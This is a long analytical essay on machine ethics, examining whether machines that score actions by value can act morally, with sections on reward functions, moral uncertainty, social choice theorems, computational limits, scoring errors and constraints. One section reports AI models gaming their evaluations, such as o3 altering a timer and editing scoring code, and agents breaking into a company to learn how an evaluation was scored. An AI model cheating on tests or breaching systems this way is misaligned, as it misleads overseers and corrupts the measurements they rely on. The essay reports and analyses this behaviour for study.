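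Suppose a care robot can take one resident into the garden each day, and over Monday and Tuesday it should take Rosa and Tom once each. Taking Rosa earns a reward of r₁ on Monday or r₂ on Tuesday, and taking Tom earns t₁ or t₂. The two fair plans earn r₁ + t₂ and t₁ + r₂, and the two unfair plans earn r₁ + r₂ and t₁ + t₂. Both pairs have the same total, r₁ + r₂ + t₁ + t₂, so the fair plans can't both score higher than both unfair ones.

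The designer can solve this by including Monday's choice in the robot's description of Tuesday and rewarding a change. The obstacle was the robot's lack of memory, not the use of a single number. But Abel and colleagues note that rewards based on history become harder to learn from as the history gets longer. They give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. In small random environments, most of their tests included tasks that no reward function could express. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but none that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the machine will operate.

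Later papers looked for the exact limits of the hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) found that goals must meet the four conditions above, and a fifth about timing, for the hypothesis to hold. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examined tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. One modal task is to remain able to undo one's actions.

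Silver and his co-authors claimed that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that weighted sums cannot select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three plans give Rosa and Tom welfare of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the equal plan always scores 4 and one of the unequal plans always scores at least 5, so no weights select the equal plan. Somebody who cares most about the worse-off person would choose it.

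The lower of the two totals is a single number that still ranks the plans as that person would. But a daily reward can't simply be the lower of the two daily figures. If Rosa gets 4 on Monday and Tom gets 4 on Tuesday, the lower figure is 0 on both days, even though each ends up with 4. So the mathematical objection counts more against weighted sums and simple daily rewards than against a single final score.

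The practical objections of Vamplew and colleagues are stronger. If a machine keeps a separate tally for each objective, people can see how it traded one against another and change the balance, often without retraining it. The machine can also detect an unfamiliar trade-off and ask for help. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could try to contact a responsible person or shut down safely. But if the parrot flies straight at the machinery, there is no time for either, and the system has to act on some ranking. Separate tallies postpone the choice of a single scale and make it easier to inspect, but they don't always avoid it.

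### Averaging moral theories

People who are unsure which moral theory is right face a similar problem, because they have to combine the theories' verdicts. A common proposal is to choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness. To calculate this, we take the score each theory gives the action (its choiceworthiness), multiply it by our credence in the theory (how likely we think it is to be true), and add the results. In a society that disagrees, we can instead multiply by the share of people who hold each theory.

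*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. One room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade lasts, and another contains an unconscious patient. The robot can deal with the fire in only one room. A utilitarian calculation favours saving the insulin, while a duty to help anyone in immediate danger favours saving the patient.

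The credences start at 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. But the small robot can't forecast the blockade reliably, so Szabo and Modgil lower the credence in utilitarianism for the left room only. They give utilitarianism's judgement there a reliability of 0.1 and use the smaller of 0.1 and 0.6 as its new credence. They then divide both credences by their sum, 0.5, so that the credences add up to 1. This gives 0.2 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for deontology.

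| | Credence, left room | Score, left room | Credence, right room | Score, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Deontology | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 0.2 | | 1.2 |

The robot goes to the patient. The arithmetic is right, apart from a harmless slip where the paper prints 0.9 × 0 instead of 0.8 × 0. But the adjustment doesn't change the choice, because with the original credences the left room scores 0.6 and the right room still scores 1.2. The robot chooses the patient because deontology's highest score is 3 and utilitarianism's is 1. If both were 1, the robot would go to the insulin under the original credences, by 0.6 to 0.4, and to the patient under the adjusted ones, by 0.4 to 0.2.

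It is hard to justify the 3. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by 3 leaves its verdicts unchanged, and no fact about either theory determines how many units of utilitarian value equal one unit of deontological value. The choice of units can even let an unlikely theory determine the result. If someone has a credence of 0.001 in a theory that scores a lie at −1,000,000, that theory contributes −1,000 to the lie's total and may outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Szabo and Modgil accept that expected choiceworthiness is prone to it.

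A designer could stretch or shrink every theory's scores to run from 0 to 1. With the original credences, the robot would then save the insulin, so rescaling can reverse the decision. Rescaling also gives equal influence to a theory on which the choice hardly matters and one on which it is a matter of life and death. The designer could instead use a vote among the theories, which requires only their rankings but ignores how much is at stake.

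Changing the credences separately for each action can also make the robot choose an action that both theories rank lower. In another version of the example, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under act utilitarianism. Under a two-level theory, which follows rules where it has them and calculates otherwise, the left room scores 4 and the right room 3. After adjustment, the credences in act utilitarianism and the two-level theory are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, and about 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The left room's combined score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the right room's is about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot goes right.

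Szabo and Modgil defend this result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the total. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a lower admission rate than men overall but, according to Szabo and Modgil, a higher one in each department, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison doesn't seem to help, because an admission rate of zero means that nobody got in, but a moral theory's zero is arbitrary. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, the left room still scores 1 higher under that theory, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. A shift that changes nothing in the theory shouldn't change what the robot does. Doubt about the blockade is doubt about a forecast, and the designer could express it in the probabilities instead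 of the credences.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* avoids putting every theory's judgements into one unit. Utilitarian worth can be a number, while a plan either breaks an absolute rule against stealing or doesn't. The people who approve the system rank the theories, and may rank some of them equally. Where theories tie in rank, the planner judges each possible outcome of a plan in hindsight. It counts an objection under a theory if, by that theory, an alternative turned out better and was also expected to be better at the time. For example, a company that chose to research a life-saving drug rather than cosmetics, and failed, would face no objection to that choice. The planner picks the plan with the lowest total of objections, weighted by their probability.

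One test of this uses Hal, the diabetic who could take Carla's insulin. When Hal's and Carla's lives rank equally, he takes the insulin, and the total is 0.109. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raises the total to 0.237, but he still takes the insulin. If the ban instead allows theft with compensation, the total is 0.147 and he leaves as much money as he can. When Carla's life ranks first, he has to wait at home.

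This is a better way to treat a rule that has no natural numerical value. But the planner avoids choosing units by counting an objection the same whether the loss is large or small. The number of possible histories it has to examine can also grow exponentially, and its authors recommend it only for small problems.

### Adding up people

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a group's score has to be a weighted sum of its members' scores. He assumed that each person's preferences and the group's ranking all meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The theorem doesn't fix the units of each member's scores or show that the weights are equal. If we multiply all of one member's scores by 10 and divide that member's weight by 10, the group's scores stay the same. Harsanyi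 needed a separate argument from impartiality to justify equal weights.

The theorem poses a problem for anyone who gives extra weight to the badly off. Suppose Ann and Ben can either have 10 units of welfare each for certain, or share a coin toss that gives them 25 each or nothing. If each cares only about their own average welfare, both prefer the toss, which averages 12.5 units each. The square-root method from the discussion of Rawls scores the certain option at about 6.3 and the toss at 5, so it ranks the certain option higher even though both people prefer the toss.

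Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the group's ranking meets the independence condition. If Ann and Ben need the same drug equally and there is only one dose, giving it to either of them scores 1, and tossing a coin also scores 1 on average. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can count having had no chance as part of a bad outcome, but then the scores have to include fairness, and somebody has to decide how much fairness is worth.

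Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns groups that must decide using only their members' rankings of the options. Suppose three siblings disagree about how to look after their father.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Home nurse | Care home | Ann's house |
| Ben | Care home | Ann's house | Home nurse |
| Cara | Ann's house | Home nurse | Care home |

They prefer a nurse to a care home, a care home to Ann's house, and Ann's house to a nurse, each by two to one, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while also meeting three requirements: the group follows any unanimous preference, its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no one person always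 decides.

Arrow's theorem doesn't refute Harsanyi's, because it leaves out how strongly people feel. If Ann mildly prefers a nurse and Ben dreads one, their rankings don't show how much stronger Ben's feeling is. If the siblings' scores were comparable, they could add them up and avoid the circle. But they would have to know that Ben's 8 means the same as Ann's 8, and each would have a reason to exaggerate.

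The computer scientist Peter Eckersley used another set of impossibility results, about populations of different sizes, to argue that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have utility functions. Suppose 1,000 people have a welfare of 100 each. Adding another 1,000 people with lives worth living, at 10 each, doesn't seem to make things worse. It then seems better if all 2,000 have 60. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which most people think is worse than the original 1,000. No single ranking can respect all these judgements. Eckersley proposed giving machines uncertain objectives instead, such as a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or several complete rankings with a probability for each.

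The results don't fully support this conclusion. They show that some of our judgements conflict, but one of them may be mistaken, and some philosophers accept the enormous population. A machine with several possible rankings also has to act. If it averages their scores, it has a utility function again. If it stops whenever they disagree, stopping may be the worst option, as with the parrot. Eckersley's proposal is most useful where the machine can hand the decision to a person and delay does little harm.

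### Who chooses the perspective

None of these theorems settles whose values and weights to use. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) leaves that choice to designers, who supply the agent's utility function or rules. The agent itself only has to behave as an ethical person would. Bench-Capon considers preferences between values subjective and looks for a more objective basis in Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, which runs from food and shelter up to self-fulfilment. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, storing food for winter serves a more basic need than playing in the summer, so it is right to work.

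A hierarchy of needs is a reasonable guide when people lack food, but a designer still has to choose which perspective to take. The man who refused a life-saving antibiotic for religious reasons put a higher need before survival. A designer who always put survival first would override him, but the ethicists who trained MedEthEx thought the health worker should accept his decision.

Designers also have a weak claim to decide alone. Vamplew and colleagues point out that engineers are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not bear responsibility for how people use the system. Owners have a better claim where a machine affects only them. But in surveys of Americans published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a greater number of pedestrians, yet preferred to ride in cars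 that protected their passengers. If owners chose, pedestrians would bear the risk of a decision they had no say in.

The public can choose through surveys, but people's answers depend on the options they see. Szabo and Modgil imagine respondents who say that a car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, killing its passenger, to avoid three pedestrians. A real car might be able to scrape along the wall and seriously injure one pedestrian, but the survey doesn't show what respondents would think of that. A majority may also care too little about a minority that the machine affects most.

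The people affected have the strongest claim, since they live with the results, but they often disagree, and some, such as young children, can't take part. A machine can at least consider more than one standpoint. *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes an agent that stores moral values and rules separately from the principles it uses to decide what is right, and can replace its own with another agent's. A care robot built this way could check whether an action its owner favours is also acceptable by the patient's standards, but somebody would still have to decide what the robot does when it isn't.

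The choice matters for claim B because a scorer can follow a vicious perspective perfectly. Suppose a landlord's program scores applicants for a flat and gives no weight to the interests of one ethnic group. If its forecasts and sums are correct and it always picks the highest score, it discriminates without making an error by its own standards. A defender can fairly reply that claim B is only that the mechanism *can* produce ethical behaviour, not that it always will. But whether it does then depends on the perspective, so the defender has to say which perspectives qualify.

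One answer is to require impartiality, so that equal interests count equally. This rules out the landlord's weights but not every vicious perspective. R. M. Hare discussed a fanatical Nazi who would accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. He applies his ideal to everyone, including himself, and it is still monstrous. A utilitarian can reply that the Nazi's ideal is only one preference among many and that his victims' interests outweigh it. This works if the interests add up that way, but enough fanatics would reverse the total. Impartiality may also exclude too much, since it seems to forbid a parent to favour her own child.

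Another answer is that a perspective qualifies if people chose it by a fair procedure. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that designers should look for principles that people who disagree about morality could still endorse, rather than try to identify the true moral theory. This gives the losing side a reason to accept a decision that they wouldn't have if it rested on a designer's private opinion. But a fair procedure doesn't guarantee that the decision is right. If tenants and landlords voted fairly for the discriminatory weights, an excluded applicant would still have a complaint about the weights themselves.

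We could protect her by exempting some rights from any vote and letting people choose the remaining weights. That seems the most defensible arrangement for a machine that affects many people. But somebody has to justify those rights by moral argument before the scoring begins. The program's high scores are no evidence either way to someone who thinks the landlord's weights are correct.

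## What follows when the computed value differs from the true value

The landlord's program applied a vicious standard accurately. Even if another designer chooses the right values and weights, the number her machine computes for an action can differ from the action's true value. The machine cannot examine every plan, its forecasts may be wrong, and it works from a description of the values that people wrote down or that it learned from examples.

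### Too many plans to score

Picking the best action from a scored list takes little computation. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, imagines an oracle that returns the value of any action's outcome in one step. The machine queries the oracle once for each action and stores the best so far, so twice as many actions take about twice as long. If it needs separate queries for pleasure, fairness and trust, the work triples, which is still manageable.

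When a plan combines several actions, the machine cannot work out its value by adding up the values of the actions. Either of two drugs may help a patient, for example, while both together kill her. The machine therefore has to query the oracle about every combination, and the order of the actions may matter too.

| Actions available, each usable once | Plans, ignoring order | Plans, counting order |
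|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The middle column is 2ⁿ − 1 for n actions, and the last column grows roughly as fast as n factorial. If the machine can also repeat actions, 10 actions over 20 steps give 10²⁰ plans. A computer that scored a billion plans a second would need more than 3,000 years to score them all.

A real machine has no oracle and must forecast. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain events in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. In Stenseke's example, a public holiday affects how many operators are at work in a railway station, which affects how stressed they are and how likely a runaway trolley is. Computing the probabilities in such networks, even approximately, is "NP-hard". If a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists accept is true, no method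 can do it in a reasonable time for every large network. If the machine sees only part of its situation and must plan for an unlimited future, no program can find the best plan in every case.

Other agents make value harder to compute, because the machine has to forecast what they will do while they forecast what it will do. Bench-Capon illustrates this with the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which an insect that plays all summer survives the winter only if another has worked and shares its food. If, to use invented numbers, playing is worth 1, working −1 and starving −10, then an 80 per cent chance of being fed makes playing worth 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1, the same as working. Playing is better whenever the chance is higher. So if each insect is 90 per cent sure that the other will work and share, both play and both starve.

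Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He finds similar difficulties for machines that follow rules and machines that learn virtues, so a designer can't avoid them by abandoning consequentialism. But most of these results concern the worst case. The pill robot has only three actions to compare, and a network in which each event depends only on the one before it stays easy to compute however long it grows. Stenseke replies that a simplified network may misrepresent the real causes, and that an approximate answer may be far from the best, for example worth 50 when the best is worth 100. His results rule out a machine that finds the best plan in every situation. Claim B can still be true, since a machine may behave ethically without being perfect, but its designer then has to show that the shortcuts are good enough for the job.

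### Effects nobody can foresee

A faster computer would not help with remote effects. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Many ordinary acts have effects on this scale because they change when people meet or conceive children, which changes who is born in that generation and in later ones. We can see only a tiny part of the total consequences.

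Consequentialists usually answer that the unforeseeable effects cancel. For all the bandit knew, the woman's descendants were as likely to include somebody who prevented a massacre as somebody who ordered one. Suppose sparing her has a foreseeable benefit of 10 units, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion units of good and an equal chance of a billion units of harm. The two remote possibilities contribute +1,000 and −1,000, so the expected value is still 10. Lenman objected that this treats ignorance of the chances as knowledge that they are equal.

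Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that the cancelling works in cases like the bandit's but not in all. Sometimes we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no way to weigh them against each other. For example, a charity that saves children from malaria probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this will help later generations and that it will burden them. Suppose the direct benefit is 100 and reasonable estimates of the later effects run from −1,000 to +1,200. The total is then between −900 and +1,300, so we can't tell whether it is positive.

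Cluelessness is a problem for claim A itself if "value" means the value of an act's actual consequences. We are certain that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, but nobody is certain how doing so would affect the world in five centuries. If actual consequences determined whether the act was wrong, we ought to be no surer that it is wrong than we are of those effects. A version of A that uses expected value explains our certainty better, though it has no clear answer in Greaves's harder cases. Ross would also have trouble with those cases, because his list includes a duty to do good, but he can rely on other duties when he can't tell what does most good.

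Machines usually avoid the problem by giving little weight to the distant future. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces a reward 500 steps away to less than 1 per cent of its size. Discounting makes the sums manageable, but somebody's suffering doesn't matter less because it is many steps away.

### A criterion that nobody has to calculate

Critics object that nobody could calculate all the consequences of an act. Bench-Capon replies that Bentham never expected people to use his calculus for every judgement. Value can be the criterion of rightness even if people decide what to do in some other way.

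Railton (1984) developed the reply in detail in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*. He distinguished subjective consequentialists, who try to determine at every choice which act would do the most good, from objective consequentialists, who hold only that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. He recommended being a "sophisticated" consequentialist, who is committed to the objective standard and uses whatever way of deciding best meets it. His standard is a weighted sum of several goods, including happiness, knowledge, autonomy and beauty, so it has the same form as the scoring formula, although he doesn't ask anyone to calculate it before acting.

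One reason not to calculate before every act is that deliberation takes time. A strict calculator must first decide how long to think about a choice, and before that, how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist relies on habits that give more thought to important choices and none to which shoelace to tie first. She also trains herself to act at once in emergencies. Suppose acting at once is right in 90 emergencies out of 100, while stopping to calculate always identifies the right act but comes too late in 30. If the stakes are equal, the habit does better by 90 to 70, even though a moment's thought would have prevented some of its 10 mistakes.

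The same reasoning can support having a character that leads a person to knowingly do less good. Railton describes a husband, Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his unhappy wife when the fare could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village. Juan does wrong by the objective standard. But a man who could stay home and donate the fare might be less devoted to his wife, become more cynical, and do less good over his whole life.

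Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton's solution fails for friendship because the conditions that govern a relationship, as well as the agent's motives, help to determine what kind of relationship it is. Juan acts from love, but he would seek a different life if he came to think his own was morally indefensible. Railton sees nothing objectionable in that condition, and it is hard to disagree if the alternative is a man who would keep his life as it is no matter how much it harmed others. The objection has more force if a slight shortfall in total value is enough to end the marriage.

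Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to reason as Kantians. A consequentialist would then have reason to become a Kantian, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Consequentialism could still be the correct account of which acts are right. In this story, value is the sole basis of moral action, but scoring actions by their value cannot make people or machines behave ethically, because any machine that scored actions this way would bring on the demon's punishment.

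Whether a machine can use the reply depends on who does the calculating. If the designer does it, she can keep value as the criterion and give the machine a simpler procedure, such as calling for help at once when a patient falls. This is sensible, but it gives up part of B, because the machine is then following a rule whose author has already compared the values.

Some of Railton's reasons also apply only to people. He mentions a timid employee who will never ask for a rise if he stops to think about it, and a tightrope walker who must not reflect on the value of concentrating. A machine can't lose its nerve, but it can still run short of time and is still likely to make errors, and better hardware helps only with the shortage of time.

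### Why the top score is usually too high

A machine that picks the action with the highest score is more likely to pick one whose score is too high than one whose score is too low. Scoring errors therefore matter more than they would if they were equally likely to raise or lower the chosen action's score.

Suppose several actions are equally good and each score differs from the true value by a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest score tends to be too high because it has the largest error. On average, it exceeds the true value by about 1.5 with 10 actions, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. A longer list of actions is less likely to omit the best one, but it also creates more chances for an action to be chosen because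 of an error in its score.

Choosing the action with the highest score can still be the best policy. Suppose the true values of 1,000 actions also vary, with the same spread as the errors. The highest score will then be about 4.6, of which roughly half is error. The chosen action is worth only about 2.3, but a random choice would be worth 0 on average, and no other way of using the scores does better. People who approve an action because it scored 4.6 should know that it is probably worth about half that.

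Errors do the most damage when some scores are less reliable than others. A care robot might have 10 familiar ways to calm a distressed patient, each worth exactly 1, and 1,000 untried ways worth 0, whose scores have the random errors described above. The highest-scoring untried way will score about 3.2, so the robot will choose it and lose a benefit of 1. Its designer can prevent this by reducing unreliable scores towards the average for actions of that kind, but only if she knows how unreliable they are. She usually knows least about strange actions, where a mistake could be worst.

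### Goals that do not interpret themselves

Besides the random errors discussed so far, errors can come from the wording of the values. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that any rule or goal has endlessly many interpretations, some of which fit the words but not what the speaker meant. They take the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that no rule contains the criteria for its own application. A machine told to make people happy might learn that happy people smile, and then paralyse everyone's face into a grin. If the designer adds a definition of happiness, the machine has to interpret that definition too.

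American football illustrates the problem. Players once invented the "flying wedge", in which the team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. It broke no rule, but it was dangerous, and dull to play and watch. The sport banned it because it defeated the point of the game, which was to encourage skill and flair. No rule had mentioned these qualities, and people may not have realised how much they cared about them until the wedge appeared. Tax law develops in a similar way, as lawmakers keep closing loopholes.

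Badea and Artus conclude that the danger grows with a machine's power to affect the world, which they call the Law of Interpretative Exposure. A chess program, for example, can't hurt anyone, however it interprets its goal. They state the relation as a proportion but don't measure it, so it is better to treat it as a rule of thumb. The law supports their advice to give a machine no more power than its moral reasoning can handle, perhaps starting with machines that only advise.

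They also propose guiding machines by values, which they compare to the spirit of a game. The machine would put its moral goals before its practical ones, and the designer would examine its behaviour and adjust the machine until it showed good character. They consider the vagueness of a word like "honesty" an advantage because it lets the machine find its own way of being honest.

But stated values have the same problem, as Badea and Artus partly concede. They accept that anything we convey in words or code needs interpretation and that every program has to start from some representation. "Honesty" is at least as open to perverse readings as "Do not lie". They hope to show the machine what a value means through examples and correction instead of telling it. They suggest, among other things, using values that depend on other people's opinions, such as being trusted, which a trainer can measure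 by asking whether people trust the machine. This gives the machine a clear target, but it could reach that target by deceiving people, as a confidence trickster does.

The argument proves little about how often machines will go wrong. A rule's endlessly many possible readings aren't equally likely, and people follow most rules without considering any strange ones. Wittgenstein himself thought that we can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what we do. A language model trained on human writing picks up much of this ordinary practice. The flying wedge suggests a harder problem, though, since the players knew what football was for and still used the wedge because it scored.

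### Machines that pursue a score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the true value changes as a machine optimises an imperfect score. They couldn't ask people about every answer, so they used a large reward model's scores in place of the true value and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, or trained a language model to produce them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large reward model's score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

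For selecting the best of n answers, they found that this formula fitted the true score well:

d × (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

In this formula, d measures how far the selection has moved from typical answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the best of 10 answers has a true score of about 0.83, the best of 150 about 1.00 and the best of 100,000 about 0.61. Past a certain point, choosing a higher-scoring answer leads to a worse one on average, unlike in the example of 1,000 actions with random errors, where a higher score still meant a better action on average. This happens because the highest-scoring answers are unusual in ways that the small reward model scores inaccurately. Larger reward models reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

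The models in that experiment were weak by today's standards, and they optimised text. More recent systems can affect how people measure their success. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could see the scoring code. On another set, where it usually couldn't, it cheated in under 1 per cent. When asked to make a program faster, it once altered the timer instead. When METR asked whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, the model consistently answered that it did not. Wording the task more clearly would probably not have prevented the cheating, just as clearer wording would not have taught the football players anything new.

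*ImpossibleBench* (2025) made cheating unambiguous by giving models programming tasks with tests that contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by disregarding the instructions, and leading models often did.

By June 2026, the problem affected measurements of what models can do. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that cheating could change the estimate by a large factor, and it didn't consider the figures robust. In August 2026, METR reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently in large part to find out how the evaluation was scored.

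None of these scores measured morality, and most of o3's attempts involved no cheating. The results still bear on claim B, because training had rewarded high scores and the models sometimes achieved them in ways that defeated the score's purpose. Designers would have the same worry about a machine with a perfect list of human values if it could alter the sensor that reports whether a patient is in pain.

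### Aiming lower

If scoring errors are concentrated among the top-ranked actions, a machine can avoid many of them by not always choosing the highest-scoring action. A satisficer might take the first action it finds that scores above a threshold. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed another design, the quantilizer, which starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as those people would take in the same position, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by score and chooses at random from the top portion, such as the top tenth.

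The table compares these rules in the two cases described earlier. In both, there are 1,000 actions with random errors in their scores.

| Rule | Equally good actions: how far the choice is overrated | Actions that vary as much as the errors: true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| First action that scores above 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
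| Random choice | 0 | 0 |

When the errors are random and equally large, choosing a lower-scoring action reduces the overrating but also gives up real value. Choosing lower makes more sense when a few actions might have enormous errors. Taylor proved that a quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of ordinary actions does at most 10 times as much expected harm as choosing from those actions without looking at the scores. If people in that position would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer would do so at most one time in 100,000, however wrong its scores for disasters are.

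This guarantee holds even if the score is wrong, but it depends on ordinary actions being fairly safe. If landlords usually discriminate, a quantilizer that copies landlords may discriminate too, perhaps more often than they do. The risk also accumulates, so 1,000 independent decisions, each with a risk of one in 100,000, carry a combined risk of about 1 per cent. A satisficer has no comparable guarantee, because a disastrous action with a wildly inflated score passes any threshold, and the satisficer may choose it.

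### Limits that the score cannot override

Another approach is to forbid some behaviour outright and let the machine maximise only within what remains. Rodriguez-Soto's group does this in its designs by giving the ethical reward a large weight, but an unexpectedly large error elsewhere in the total can outweigh any finite weight. A constraint outside the score can't be outweighed this way because it isn't part of the total.

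Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a robot that reminds an elderly woman to take her medicine, helps her shower and makes her breakfast. She may not want these done in the quickest order, and she may like to linger over her coffee. Makarova and Abbas use the reward for getting the tasks done and state the social limits separately, as a logical formula with a probability, such as "reach the goal without entering a hazard with a probability of at least 0.85".

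The program starts with a policy that satisfies the formula. It then goes through the possible situations one at a time and changes what the robot does in each one only if the change keeps the probability high enough and increases the expected reward. Makarova and Abbas prove that this process ends in a permitted policy that no single change can improve, though a policy that differs in two places at once might be better.

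This happened in one of Makarova and Abbas's two test problems, a small robot grid with six situations. To help the program escape second-best policies, they let it sometimes try a random permitted action. On the harder version of the task, the program found the best permitted policy in 42 of 100 runs under the best setting. They learned which policy was best by trying every one, which is possible in toy problems like these but would be impossible on a hospital ward. The formula also permits a 15 per cent chance of failure. Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of components, but how much risk a patient should bear is also a moral question.

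Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compare five designs for a rescue vehicle. A user tells the vehicle to save one particular victim, and on the way it may find others. It can carry two people, and each victim has a deadline after which rescue is impossible. Some areas are hazardous, and entering one breaks a norm. The designs that look for extra rescues use this score:

100 × (people rescued) + 50 × (people on board) − 100 × (deaths) − (hazard exposure) − (time)

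The "amoral" design only carries out the assigned rescue. The utilitarian design diverts to another nearby victim if that raises the score. The deontic design carries out the assigned rescue but avoids hazards. A combined design avoids hazards and accepts extra rescues. The "dutiful" design does both only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

The researchers ran every design on the same 1,000 random maps, each with five victims, once with a time penalty for entering hazards and once without. The table gives the results without the penalty.

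| Design | Assigned victim saved | Entered hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% | Yes |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% | Yes |
| Deontic | 81.1% | Never |
| Combined | 50.7% | Never |
| Dutiful | 81.1% | Never |

The dutiful vehicle saved an average of 1.54 people per map, compared with 1.36 for the combined one, so not abandoning the assigned victim increased the total number of people saved. The combined vehicle probably did worse because of an error in its score. It scores a detour only up to the point where it picks up the extra victim, which earns 50 points for having someone on board. If the detour later makes the assigned victim miss his deadline, the score leaves out the resulting loss of 100 points. The check on the deadline corrects this error. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the dutiful vehicle was limited to one extra rescue per map and the combined one wasn't.

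The ban on hazards had mixed effects. When entering a hazard slowed the vehicles down, the deontic vehicle saved 81.3 per cent of its assigned victims and the amoral one 72.6 per cent, because going around was often quicker. Without that delay, the amoral vehicle saved every assigned victim, while the deontic vehicle, which differed only in obeying the ban, lost nearly one in five. Hazards did not hinder the rescue in that version, so those victims were lost for little benefit. A limit set outside the score is protected from errors in the score, but the limit itself can still be wrong, and Badea and Artus would add that "hazard" also needs interpretation.

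### Whether the limits count against value

Somebody who believes claim A can accept all of these remedies, because A concerns true value and the remedies deal with errors in computed value. A consequentialist designer should build a vehicle that keeps its commitments if it saves more people than one that doesn't. She would be doing what Railton recommends for people, choosing a disposition for its results and accepting that it will sometimes produce the wrong act.

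We can test why someone supports a constraint by asking whether she would keep it if every score were correct. In that case, the deadline check would not be needed to save more lives, and the ban on harmless hazards would be a mistake. Anyone who would still forbid the surgeon to kill the healthy man is relying on the moral arguments for constraints. Those arguments count against at least the consequentialist form of A, and they are no stronger when scores are unreliable.

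Makarova and Abbas show that a constraint outside the machine's score may itself come from value. In the logic they use, an agent ought to bring about whatever is true when it acts for the best expected value. The formula that limits the robot therefore stands for a second, unstated reward, and the robot maximises its task reward among the policies that score best on the unstated one. But they never have this second reward, and they point out that people might need the logical formula to decide what the reward should be, which would be circular in the same way as a ranking built from verdicts. Their design is therefore compatible with A but gives no evidence for it.

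The need for limits counts against the simplest form of B, in which a machine computes V(a) for every action it could take and always picks the highest-scoring one. In a more cautious version, the designer does the scoring. She compares whole designs by their results and builds the best one, whether or not that design scores actions. She can make the same kinds of error, and she will usually overrate the design that performs best in testing. But she has fewer options to compare than the machine, and she can test the chosen design again on new cases before it is used with patients.

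## Whether choosing the highest-valued action amounts to acting morally

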